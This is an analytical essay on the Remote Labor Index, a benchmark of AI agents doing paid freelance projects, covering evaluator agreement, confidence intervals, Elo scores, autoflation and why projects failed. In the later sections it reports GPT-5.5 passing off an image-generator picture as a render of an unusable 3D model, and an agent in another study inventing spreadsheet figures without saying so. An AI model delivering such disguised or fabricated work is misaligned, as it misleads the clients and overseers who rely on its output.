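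Brand and Burnham object that little is known about how the evaluators adopted the client's point of view, and that the evaluators might have judged superficial features instead. The training addresses part of this objection, since evaluators watched instructional videos, read documents on the procedure, and had to check the work against the brief as well as the human deliverable. But they weren't spending their own money and had no use for the ring or the floor plan. The researchers did not test the objection directly by showing some of the agents' work to the clients who had commissioned the originals.

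### Why the team gave up checklists

The researchers first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that an agent could satisfy every item and still deliver work below professional standard, especially in design.

For example, one brief asks for a browser game called Mega Merge, in which objects fall into a box and identical ones combine into something bigger. The game must have realistic bouncing, a score at the top of the screen, relaxing music, a distinct sound when two objects merge, and a total size under 5 megabytes. An agent could meet all of these requirements with graphics so crude that no client would publish the game. The team could add "looks professional" to the checklist, but the evaluator would still have to make an overall judgement. A checklist can also fail good work for a minor fault, such as a game that is slightly too large.

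Checklists suit some other kinds of work better. Brand and Burnham think they are reasonable for APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks, because most of its answers are text containing facts that a model can check one by one.

The Remote Labor Index modeled its evaluation on expert review of scientific papers and grant applications, in which a reviewer studies the whole submission and explains a verdict. This saves time because an evaluator can go straight to a serious fault, but it gives no partial credit. The evaluators' written reasons partly make up for this, and the researchers later used about 400 evaluations to study why projects failed.

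### Twenty minutes for each project

The team asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on a project. A few went over, but the average was 11.4 minutes. At that pace, three evaluations of all 240 projects take about 137 hours for each agent.

These evaluations were fast compared with those in OpenAI's test of professional tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts took over an hour for each comparison, although the tasks were shorter than the Remote Labor Index's projects, taking a professional seven hours on average.

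Twenty minutes is too short to inspect a large project in full. The apartment brief requires at least 25 files, which leaves less than 50 seconds for each, even if the evaluator ignores the professional's versions. But one serious fault is enough to reject the work, and the agents of 2025 usually made faults that were easy to see. The limit matters more for good work, where a hurried evaluator might overlook a misplaced wall and accept the plan. It was therefore more likely to make evaluators accept bad work than reject good work. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluations to take longer as the agents improved.

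### The evaluators knew which work was human

The viewer labelled the professional's work as the "reference" and the agent's as the "alternative", so the evaluators knew which work came from a machine. They had also studied a list of common AI mistakes, such as unreadable text in pictures and objects that change shape from one file to the next, but they had no similar list of common human mistakes.

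Knowing which work came from an AI could have made the evaluators harsher towards the agents. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the labels in GDPval, but this did not hide the source completely, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

The RLI evaluators needed to know which work was the professional's to apply the allowance for flaws that the agent's and the professional's work shared. The team could still have tested for bias by showing some evaluators one unlabelled deliverable at a time and asking whether a client would accept it. That would also have shown how often evaluators reject professional work, since the study assumes they never do. Many of the agents' failures, such as empty files, were too obvious for labels to matter, so bias would mainly have affected the close cases. But the best agent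 had only six successes, so a few close cases could have changed its score a lot.

### What 94.4% agreement means

The researchers revised their instructions until evaluators agreed with one another at least 85% of the time on a random subset of projects. Evaluators using the final version agreed 94.4% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of high reliability.

The agreement rate is much less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the work failed. Someone who rejected every project without looking at the work would agree 95% of the time with an evaluator who passed 5%. Two people who passed projects at random would also agree often. If each passed 5%, both would pass 0.25% of the projects and both would reject 90.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. If each passed 2.5%, they would agree on about 95%.

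Mazeika and colleagues do not report what percentage of the work each evaluator passed, so one cannot calculate how much better than chance the evaluators agreed. For direct comparisons between two agents, they report 56.9% agreement, compared with 33% expected by chance, but they give no chance figure for the automation rate.

If 94.4% is the share of deliverables on which two evaluators reached the same verdict, pass or fail, then at least 2.8% of their verdicts must have been passes. They would have disagreed on 56 of every 1,000 deliverables, and each disagreement includes one pass, so at least 56 of their 2,000 verdicts would be passes. The table shows what 94.4% agreement would mean at that minimum and at two higher pass rates.

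| Share of work each evaluator passes | Agreement expected by chance | Chance that a second evaluator passes work the first has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 94.6% | 0% |
| 4% | 92.3% | 30% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 44% |

The evaluators agreed mainly about failures, whether the acceptance rate was the minimum or 5%. At the minimum, their agreement would have been no better than chance, and they would never have agreed on a success. At 5%, their agreement would have been considerably better than chance, but a second evaluator would still have rejected more than half of the work that the first accepted.

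Disputed projects were probably more common than successful ones. The six agents had an average automation rate of about 1.7%, or 17 in 1,000. If a third evaluator settled the 56 disagreements per 1,000, at most 17 can have ended as passes. In the other 39 or more, about 4% of all the work, two evaluators outvoted one who had accepted the deliverable. That share would be smaller if the researchers later overturned many passes, and larger if three evaluators judged every project.

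High agreement will be stronger evidence if the agents keep improving, because evaluators will agree less often by chance. If each evaluator passes 15.8% of the work, Fable 5's score, chance agreement is only about 73%. The Center for AI Safety did not publish an agreement figure with its July 2026 results, and Brand and Burnham note that it is also not public how many evaluators worked on the rounds after the original study.

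### Checking for wrong passes and wrong rejections

The researchers checked every deliverable that the evaluators had passed. They could do this because there were so few, with the six agents' final scores adding up to only 25 successes. The check mattered because a single wrong pass would have raised an agent's score by 0.4 percentage points.

The researchers checked far fewer of the rejections. Two co-authors chose 50 projects at random, judged one agent's work from each themselves, and found no case in which the evaluators had wrongly rejected it.

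A sample of 50 cannot rule out a modest number of errors. If evaluators wrongly rejected a share *r* of all the work, the probability of finding no errors in 50 checks would be (1 − *r*)⁵⁰. This probability falls to 5% when *r* is 5.8%, so the paper gives 5.8% as the upper limit on *r* with 95% confidence.

If evaluators wrongly rejected Manus's work at that rate, it completed about 14 projects in addition to the six it was credited with. Its true automation rate would then be about 8%, more than three times the published score. This is the upper limit the check allows and not a likely value, but the check could easily have missed a lower error rate too. If evaluators had wrongly rejected 2% of the work, there would still have been a 36% chance of finding no errors in 50 checks, and Manus's true score would have been about 4.5%.

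The 5.8% limit makes sense only as a share of all the work, but the paper calls it a false negative rate, which normally means the share of acceptable work that evaluators reject. Fifty random deliverables from these agents would include only about one acceptable piece, far too few to measure that share. The term can mislead readers into thinking that evaluators missed at most 5.8% of the acceptable work, in which case Manus's score would hardly change.

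The checks are still useful. If evaluators had disagreed about 4% or more of the work, a random sample of 50 would usually include about two disputed projects, and the co-authors evidently sided with the rejections. But the co-authors were not independent of the study. Checking about 300 deliverables would have lowered the upper limit to 1%, and would have taken 57 hours at the evaluators' average speed.

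The team checked all the passes but few of the rejections, so its corrections could lower the scores much more easily than raise them. Judging errors are therefore more likely to have made the 2.5% slightly too low than too high. Even if the true rate were 8%, the best agent would have failed more than nine in ten projects.

### The 2026 trial of an AI judge

Judging hundreds of projects by hand is slow and expensive, so in 2026 the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it with an AI evaluator. The evaluator opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the work of the agent being tested.

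The center adjusted the automated judge's strictness using four models that people had already evaluated: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had passed 3.3% of the four models' combined work, so the center set a single threshold at which the judge passed about the same share. It then used the judge with the same threshold on two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

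| Model | Passed by human evaluators | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

The automated judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human evaluators did, and more than twice as many of Opus 4.8's. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

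The close match on the earlier models was weak evidence that the judge worked, because the center had chosen the threshold to pass about as many deliverables as the human evaluators did, which was 32 of those models' 960. The judge could have matched that total by passing entirely different deliverables. A threshold that suits the obvious failures of older models may also be too lenient for newer ones, whose failures look more like good work.

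The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean exactly the same order, so the center's report that the judge ranked the models correctly is not quite accurate. Human evaluators put Opus 4.8 five projects ahead of GPT-5.5, a lead of a third, while the automated judge put it only two ahead, which made the two newest models look almost equal. The judge could tell a clearly better model from a worse one, but it would be unreliable for comparing models that performed similarly.

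### The bathroom picture that GPT-5.5 faked

The apartment project shows why this work is hard to judge automatically. The pictures of the new bathroom should be renders, which a program calculates from the 3D model. Every view then shows the same room, and the client can move a basin or change the tiles in the model and produce a new picture.

GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it made the picture with an image generator rather than rendering it from its 3D model. The model was a set of misshapen blocks without surface materials, so the client could not have used the files to change the design or view it from another angle.

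An evaluator can discover this only by opening the 3D file, turning the model around and comparing it with the image. The center argues that AI agents are still bad at operating this kind of software, so an AI judge tends to miss the same faults that an AI designer makes. It gives the bathroom project as an example but doesn't report whether the automated judge accepted it.

The center says that the automated judge overestimated the models, which assumes that the human verdicts are correct. The totals alone could not prove this, since the human evaluators might have become too strict. But the bathroom picture is a clear example of work that looks acceptable until someone opens the other files, and a judge that relied on appearances would pass more of this work as models got better at making pictures.

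AI judges have had similar trouble in other studies. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a patent attorney and an AI judge scored the same patent drafts. The AI judge was fairly good at telling better drawings from worse ones, but it consistently gave them higher marks than the attorney did. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts preferred literature reviews written by people to those written by AI. An AI judge reversed this preference when rating overall usefulness, giving the human reviews an Elo score of 310 and GPT-5.2's a score of 2,490. A bias like this would be especially damaging in the RLI, where every verdict compares human work with AI work.

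AI judges can do better when all the work is text. In GDPval, which includes many written reports, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge compared pairs of AI-written research reports. It agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. That test used ten pairs, but it suggests that an AI judge can be about as reliable as a person when it can read everything it needs to assess. Most RLI projects are visual or audio work, and Scale Labs still has people judge every project, which limits how often it can test new agents.

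## How the six agents scored and how firm the ranking is

Manus passed six of the 240 projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two, with the other four agents in between.

| Agent | Projects passed | Automation rate | 95% interval | Elo score | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 0.9% to 4.8% | 468 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 0.9% to 4.8% | 441 | $1,280 |
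| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | 0.6% to 4.2% | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 0.4% to 3.6% | 454 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 0.2% to 3.0% | 411 | $210 |

The Elo scores are given as whole numbers, and GPT-5's row shows its command-line results. The agents had different tools and did their work at different times, so even a large gap would not have shown which underlying model was best. The gaps are also very small. If the evaluators had rejected one more of Manus's projects and accepted one more of Grok 4's, Grok 4 would have come first.

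### How much of a score is luck

If the team had bought a different 240 projects under the same rules, Manus might have passed four of them, or nine, without being a better or worse agent. A confidence interval shows how much a score could vary because of which projects were chosen. If someone repeated the whole test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true success rate, meaning its rate on an unlimited supply of such projects. People often read a single interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true rate, but that is a slightly different claim and needs further assumptions.

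The intervals in the table use a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For *k* successes in *n* projects, the two ends of the interval are

(*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Manus, with six successes in 240, this comes to (7.92 ± 5.11) / 243.84, or 1.2% to 5.3%. The interval extends further above 2.5% than below it, since a success rate can't fall below zero.

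The more familiar method, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve and adds the same margin on both sides, works poorly here. It would give Gemini 2.5 Pro an interval from −0.3% to 2.0%, but an agent cannot complete a negative number of projects. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on 80,000 simulated AI evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions per evaluation, the familiar method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's formula came much closer to 95%, even with far fewer questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson's formula for small pass-or-fail tests.

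The intervals account for chance differences in which projects were in the set and how each run went, but not for evaluators' mistakes or the exclusion of whole categories such as writing. Either of these could push all the scores in the same direction.

The interval could be narrower if it applied only to these 240 projects, because the only remaining source of chance would be variation between runs. Measuring that variation would require repeat runs, which are cheap to produce but take evaluators many hours to judge.

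Scale Labs states under its ranking that it publishes no interval for the automation rate. At the launch, it also printed "±0.00" after each score, which suggests perfect precision. Leaving out the uncertainty is common in this field. *FlyAOC* (2026), which tests agents on organising research about fruit flies, lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld among the influential benchmarks that originally reported scores without intervals, and links the omission to the high cost of running agents. That is a weak reason for omitting an interval from the RLI, because Wilson's formula needs only the number of successes and the number of projects.

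### Was Manus really better than Gemini 2.5 Pro?

The intervals for first and last place overlap a lot, but that alone doesn't show whether the two agents differ. A more direct comparison, like the earlier one of GPT-5's two set-ups, uses only the projects that one agent passed and the other failed.

The researchers did not publish which projects each agent passed, so we don't know how many Manus and Gemini had in common. If Manus completed both of Gemini's projects and four others, the agents would differ on four projects, all in Manus's favour. If they were equally good, all four would go to the same agent 12.5% of the time. If the two agents had no successes in common, the split would be six to two, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

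Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only when chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Even the widest gap in the table does not meet this threshold, so the automation rates do not establish that any of the six agents was better than any other. With six successes, Manus would have had a significant lead only over an agent with none.

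The agents may still differ in ability. If two agents' true completion rates were 2.5% and 0.8%, one would complete about three times as many projects as the other, which would matter to anyone choosing between them. The test was too small to detect such a difference reliably. If the two agents' successes were unrelated, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 900 projects, nearly four times as many as the index has.

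Larger benchmarks have the same problem when agents' scores are close. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults. The top ten agents scored within 3.6 percentage points of each other, and no two differed significantly. The researchers then corrected the scores using stricter tests, which reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs among the top 30 agents. Removing the same share of successes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise.

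Dong and colleagues recommend sorting agents into tiers, starting a new tier only when an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the tier above. By this rule, all six RLI agents belong in one tier. *CoArena* (2026), a leaderboard design based on people's preferences, shows an uncertain position as a range, such as "1 to 2". In that format, each of the six agents would have the range "1 to 6". *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) also concludes from other public results that close ranks often give no good reason to name a winner.

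The main finding of October 2025 does not depend on how the agents rank. The top of Manus's interval is only 5.3%, so an agent that could complete, say, one project in ten would hardly have scored this low because of an unlucky choice of projects. The same formula gives an interval of about 12% to 21% for the July 2026 score of 15.8%, well above all six 2025 intervals, so the later growth is also much too large to be luck.

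### How the researchers calculated the Elo scores

The automation rate also separates the agents poorly because it gives no credit for near misses, and each agent failed at least 234 projects.

Dong and colleagues found a similar effect on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. When they set the pass mark at the score of each contest's human winner, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest, so the results couldn't distinguish weak models from very weak ones.

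The Elo score gives credit for coming closer. The method is named after Arpad Elo, who devised it to rate chess players, and here a "game" is a comparison of two agents' work on the same project. The team chose the project and the two agents at random. Evaluators saw both deliverables in random order, with the professional's work beside them as a reference, and answered two questions:

- Which deliverable is closer to satisfying the brief, so that a reasonable client would accept it?
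- Which has the higher overall quality?

Evaluators could also answer that the two agents were equal. If either agent had failed the project, the team used only the answer about satisfying the brief. It used the answer about quality only when both agents had succeeded, which must have been rare because no agent passed more than six projects.

Two evaluators judged each comparison, and when they disagreed, a third also judged it. If all three gave different answers, the team recorded a tie. These comparisons took 17.4 minutes on average, about 50% longer than judging a single agent's work against the professional's. The team compared each pair of agents on at least ten projects, with a median of 25.

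Suppose evaluators compared Manus and Grok 4 on 25 projects, preferred Manus on 11 and Grok 4 on 8, and called the other 6 ties. A tie counts as half a win for each agent, so Manus has 14 wins out of 25, or 56%.

The researchers then combined the percentages for all the pairs, along with the comparisons between agents and professionals, in a *Bradley-Terry model*. This model gives every competitor one score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often evaluators prefer one to the other:

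probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400)).

The scores are the ones that best fit all the comparisons together. When two scores are equal, each side wins half the time. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. Only the differences between scores matter, so the researchers could fix one score, and they set the human professionals at 1,000.

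### What a score of 509 means

Manus's score of 509 is 491 points below the professionals'. The formula converts that gap to odds of 10^(491/400), or about 17 to 1, against Manus. The model therefore predicts that evaluators would prefer Manus's work to a professional's about 5.6% of the time.

That prediction is too favourable to Manus. Even if all six of Manus's successes count as wins, the professional's work won on 234 of the 240 projects, a ratio of 39 to 1. Some of the six may have been ties, which would make the ratio higher. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy, but one possible cause is that fitting programs often pull extreme scores towards the middle. The automation rate is the better guide to how often an agent matched a professional, and the Elo score is more useful for comparing agents.

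The differences between agents are modest. Given their scores, evaluators would prefer Manus's work to Grok 4's about 56% of the time, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 64% of the time.

With 25 projects, the percentage for a single pair could be wrong by 15 to 20 points through luck. The combined scores are more reliable because each agent was compared many times. If every pair was compared on about 25 projects, Manus had about 150 comparisons with the five other agents and GPT-5's second set-up. The scores imply that it won about 60% of them, counting each tie as half a win, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points. This is fairly good evidence that Manus was better than the other agents on average, which the automation rate could not show. Its lead over Grok 4 in particular could still be luck.

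The researchers estimated the uncertainty in the Elo scores by *bootstrapping*. They drew 100 random samples from the projects they had compared, allowing the same project to appear more than once, and recalculated the scores each time. Their chart shows the resulting 95% intervals, so readers can see how uncertain the ranking is on this measure, unlike on the automation rate.

### How often evaluators agreed about the better failure

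Two evaluators gave the same answer in only 56.9% of the comparisons between agents, against 33% by chance.

Most disagreements were mild. In 37.2% of cases, one evaluator preferred one of the deliverables and the other called it a tie. The evaluators preferred different deliverables in 5.9% of cases, and the researchers concluded from this figure that evaluators nearly always agreed on which deliverable was better.

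That conclusion depends on how many of the shared verdicts were ties, which the researchers do not report. If half were ties, two evaluators who both chose a winner would have chosen the same one about 83% of the time. If four-fifths were ties, the figure would be about 66%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

People find these comparisons hard. If one agent delivers an accurate floor plan without the bathroom pictures and the other delivers good pictures of the wrong bathroom, a client would reject both, and it is debatable which is closer to acceptable. Random disagreements of this kind mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but they also move the percentages towards 50%, so the true differences between the agents may be somewhat larger than the gaps in their Elo scores.

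### Why the Elo order differs from the main ranking

ChatGPT agent comes fifth by automation rate but third by Elo score, ahead of Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The automation rate counts only completed projects, while the Elo score also reflects whose work evaluators prefer on projects that neither agent completes. Suppose one agent completes five projects and delivers unusable files for the other 235, while another completes three and comes fairly close on most of the rest. The first agent would have the higher automation rate, but evaluators would prefer the second agent's work on most projects, so the second would have the higher Elo score.

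ChatGPT agent passed two fewer projects than Sonnet 4.5 but led it by about 13 Elo points, which means evaluators would prefer ChatGPT agent's work roughly 52% of the time. These differences are too small to establish which agent was better.

The six agents offer little support for the researchers' further claim that the Elo scores show steady improvement, with newer models generally scoring higher than older ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the older models, came last, which fits the claim. But Sonnet 4.5, the newest, came fourth, and Manus came first although most of its work predated several of the other agents. All six also date from the same year, and their different tools may have affected the scores as much as their age did.

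### What the agents would have earned

The *dollars earned* measure adds up the professionals' prices for the projects an agent passed, though nobody paid the agents. An agent that passed every project would have a total of $143,991.

Manus earned 1.2% of that total. The projects it completed successfully were worth about $287 on average, less than half the average project price of $632.60. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two successful projects averaged $105.

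The evidence that the agents could do only the cheap jobs is weak. Manus's successful projects were worth more on average than the median project, which cost $200. Most random selections of six projects would include none of the few very expensive ones that raise the overall average. If prices follow the log-normal curve that the researchers describe, roughly a third of such selections would be worth no more than $1,720 in total.

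The order changes again on this measure, with Sonnet 4.5 moving into second place and Grok 4 falling to fourth, although both passed five projects. The dollar ranking is even less reliable than the automation rate, because one large project can outweigh all the others. An agent that completed only the $22,500 commission would have an automation rate of 0.4% but would have earned 13 times as much as Manus.

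Grok 4 and GPT-5 with the computer-use scaffold are both reported to have earned $858, Grok 4 from five projects and GPT-5 from two. This may be a coincidence, but it is unlikely enough that one of the two figures could be a copying error.

### Autoflation

The remaining measure, *autoflation*, treats the projects like the basket of goods in a consumer price index. It gives the percentage by which the cost of the whole set falls when each project is done by the cheapest method that succeeds, whether that is an agent or a professional:

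autoflation = 100% × (total human price − total cheapest price) / total human price.

In an invented example, professionals would charge $100 for a logo, $300 for an interactive chart and $1,600 for an apartment redesign, or $2,000 in total. Agent A makes an acceptable logo for $2. Agent B makes an acceptable logo for $5 and an acceptable chart for $10. Both agents fail at the apartment redesign.

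The cheapest successful methods are agent A for the logo, agent B for the chart and the professional for the apartment. Together they cost $2 + $10 + $1,600, or $1,612. This saves $388, so autoflation is 388/2,000, or 19.4%. Autoflation is much lower than agent B's automation rate of 67% because the apartment project accounts for most of the money.

A success adds nothing to autoflation if the agent costs more than the professional. This could happen with the smallest jobs, since the cheapest project in the index cost $9 and agents could spend up to $30.

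Scale Labs describes a similar measure called *cost savings*, which is the average percentage a single agent saves per project, with every project counted equally. Agent B saves 95% on the logo, 96.7% on the chart and nothing on the apartment, for an average of 63.9%. Because agents cost so little to run, an agent's cost savings will usually be only slightly below its automation rate.

According to Neurohive, autoflation had reached 4% by October 2025. The dollar totals allow a rough check. The six agents and GPT-5's second set-up together earned $6,626, or 4.6% of the value of the whole set. If the researchers counted only these runs, autoflation was at most 4.6%, and it could have been as low as about 1.2% if the other agents had succeeded only on projects that Manus also completed.

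A figure of 4% is close to the upper limit. If it is right, the agents earned most of their money on different projects, because autoflation counts each project only once, however many agents complete it. A client who knew which agent to use for each job could then have saved about three times as much as one who used only Manus.

A client would not have known this in advance. Running all six agents on all 240 projects would have cost about $3,370, at an average of $2.34 per deliverable. Someone would also have had to inspect 1,440 deliverables to find the few good ones. At the evaluators' average of 11.4 minutes each, that would have taken 274 hours and cost about $6,000 at the professionals' average rate of $22 an hour. The total cost of about $9,370 is more than the saving of about $5,760 that corresponds to autoflation of 4%.

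Autoflation leaves out both of these costs. It is also very sensitive to evaluators' mistakes, which is one reason the researchers checked every success themselves. Wrongly accepting an agent's work on the $22,500 commission would alone have raised autoflation by more than 15 percentage points.

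## Why most projects failed and which ones succeeded

Evaluators wrote a reason for every rating. To find out what had gone wrong, Mazeika and colleagues went through about 400 evaluations, grouped the complaints into four categories, and put each deliverable in at least one.

| Fault | Share of deliverables | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Work below professional standard | Child-like drawings made of simple geometric shapes |
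| Incomplete work | 35.7% | Missing parts, shortened videos, missing source files | An 8-second video for a client who ordered 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Damaged or empty files, wrong formats | An empty file in place of the work |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | Files that contradict one another | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

These figures describe what was observed in the finished files. The explanations from the researchers and others are inferences, because nobody reran the agents with one weakness removed to see whether the work improved.

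### How far to trust the counts

The four percentages add up to 113.7%. Since every deliverable had at least one fault on the list, at least 86% of them had only one, which is surprisingly little overlap for such bad work. Manus's deliverable for the earbuds project fell into two categories. The Washington Post found that Manus made no 3D model and that its earbuds changed appearance from clip to clip.

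Evaluators probably stopped as soon as they found a fault that made the work unusable. An evaluator who opened a corrupt file had no need to check whether the other files matched. The true shares are therefore probably higher, especially for inconsistencies, which evaluators find only by comparing several files. Training may have reduced this undercount, because evaluators were taught to look for inconsistencies as a typical AI mistake.

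"Poor quality" also combines very different problems. It includes crude drawings and, presumably, neat drawings of the wrong apartment. The Post showed a floor plan by the best AI system that looked plausible but was completely wrong. It also described a browser game that a person had made for $1,485 and Sonnet 4.5 made for less than $30. The AI version was playable, but the agent had ignored the client's instruction to give it a brewing theme. None of the four categories clearly covers a finished, working product that isn't what the client ordered.

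Mazeika and colleagues do not report how they chose the 400 evaluations, which cover at most about a quarter of the 1,680 deliverables from the six agents and GPT-5's second set-up. They also do not break the faults down by agent or type of work, so readers can't tell from the figures whether Manus failed for the same reasons as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if the sample was random, the difference between how often unusable files and inconsistencies occurred is small enough to be due to chance.

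### The projects that agents completed

The six agents had 25 successes between them, mostly in creative work. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to opening and closing music. They also made logos and advertisements, wrote reports, collected data from websites, and programmed interactive charts.

About 69% of the projects were visual or audio work, so an agent that succeeded equally often at everything would also have had mostly creative successes. The agents' creative successes therefore don't show that they were better at creative work than at other work. Their successes in report writing are stronger evidence of a relative strength, because the collection contains so little writing.

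One of Manus's successes was a pair of Facebook advertisements for a Halloween sale. The client supplied photographs of recipes and the wording, which gave the name of the sale, a 20% discount and a coupon code. Each advertisement is a single flat picture, so the agent could use an image generator. It didn't have to build anything that a client might rotate or edit, and the two pictures didn't need to show the same object from different sides.

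Sonnet 4.5 completed a web visualisation that required only code. Such a project suits a language model because the browser draws the shapes from the data, so the agent doesn't have to place lines by eye. Mazeika and colleagues consider simple visualisations well within the abilities of the 2025 agents, but note that they are a small part of remote labour.

Some errors in a chart can be found only by looking at it. One of the public projects is a dashboard for the World Happiness Report. The client wants a world map shaded by each country's score and a second chart, so that choosing a country in one highlights it in the other. The Post found that the AI versions looked adequate at first, but some countries had no data, text overlapped, and the legends had the wrong colours or none. Countries often disappear from maps like this because the spreadsheet and the map spell a name differently,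 which doesn't cause an error when the program runs.

Bing Liu of Scale AI told Tech Brew that agents did well at writing reports, solving software problems and combining data, but still struggled with complicated tools, ambiguous briefs and long tasks. His list of strengths leaves out the audio and image work that made up most of the successes, and the evidence on long tasks is mixed.

### Weak vision and spatial judgement

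Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers, told the Post that many failures were "kind of prosaic" and came from a lack of long-term memory and poor visual understanding, including of how an object would look after being rotated.

Both ideas also appear in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as the Remote Labor Index. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure progress towards AGI, the researchers adapted psychologists' tests of human intelligence and scored models on ten abilities, each worth ten points. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only four points for visual processing.

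Within visual processing, it scored two out of three points for generating images and zero out of two for visual reasoning. The reasoning tests include finding the drawing that shows a given shape from another angle, and deciding which flat cut-out will not fold into a cube. The gap between the two scores matches the RLI results fairly well. An agent can make a Halloween advertisement without reasoning about space, but to model the earbuds it has to combine front, back and top views into one solid object. If it cannot tell that a ridge in one picture is the edge of the stem in another, its 3D model will be wrong even if its code is well written.

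The match is suggestive, but GPT-5 was only one of the six agents. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score does not directly predict automation. Four researchers, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, worked on both papers, so the two explanations are not independent.

In a separate study, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues gave 16 office, programming and design tasks to 48 people from Upwork and to four agents: Manus, ChatGPT agent and two versions of OpenHands. The people easily read the amounts on scanned bills, but the agents struggled to. One agent made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so, much as GPT-5.5 later faked its bathroom picture.

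Poor vision cannot explain every fault on the list. An agent can run a command to check whether a file is empty or a video lasts eight seconds, without viewing either.

### Checking and repairing the work

Mazeika and colleagues put more weight on agents' inability to check their work and fix mistakes. They attribute many failures to this, especially in architecture, game development and web development, where checking the work means looking at it, listening to it or trying it out.

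An agent that draws a floor plan by writing code can't see a crooked wall until it turns the code into a picture and opens it, whereas a person drawing with a mouse sees the mistake immediately. The agent then has to notice the crooked wall, find the line of code responsible, change it and draw the plan again, and it can go wrong at every step. Games are even harder because the scene changes while the agent is studying a screenshot. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety still listed playing a real-time game to test it among the jobs that current models couldn't do.

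Agents have similar trouble with sound. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech but none for rhythm or for simple musical judgements, such as which of two notes is higher. Brand and Burnham describe a public RLI project that asks for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments, which took a professional 30 hours. A model can write notes into a score, but if it can't compare two pitches, it has no good way to tell whether the result sounds right. Separating a voice from its accompaniment is much easier for an agent, because it can use existing software to analyse the sound.

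Wang and colleagues found that agents did check their output, but the researchers describe only basic checks, such as whether a file exists and what it contains. Agents also neglected fonts, colours and layout. The researchers consider this understandable because the agents produce documents through code and never see the page.

An agent can deliver faulty work because it doesn't check its files or because it checks them and misses the fault. Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to inspect its files through screenshots, yet it completed only five projects, the same number as Grok 4, which didn't have those instructions. This suggests that telling an agent to check its work is not enough, though the two models differed in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

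Better evidence came in 2026, when the Center for AI Safety reported that agents were too optimistic about their own output and that adding a separate critic agent improved the results. This suggests that the agents were able to see the faults, since otherwise a critic built on similar technology should not have helped much. The size of the effect is unknown because the center did not publish scores with and without the critic. Still, poor checking is probably the best supported of the proposed causes, because it also explains the empty files and the videos that are far too short.

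### Memory and learning on the job

Hendrycks named memory as a main weakness in an interview after the launch. Futurism's *We Have WFH at Home* quotes him saying agents "don't have long-term memory storage and can't do continual learning from experiences". Hausenloy made the same point to the Post, adding that agents cannot remember feedback over days and weeks.

*A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 zero out of ten for storing long-term memories. The tests include recalling what someone said the day before and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia because the model has to relearn the background in every new conversation.

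This could hurt an agent within a job or from one job to the next, and the evidence for the two is quite different.

A model can take into account only a limited amount of text and other material at once, called its *context window*. As the work goes on, commands, error messages and screenshots take up space alongside the brief, and the software may shorten or drop older material. An agent could then omit the fourth of six furniture layouts, which would help explain why so much work was incomplete.

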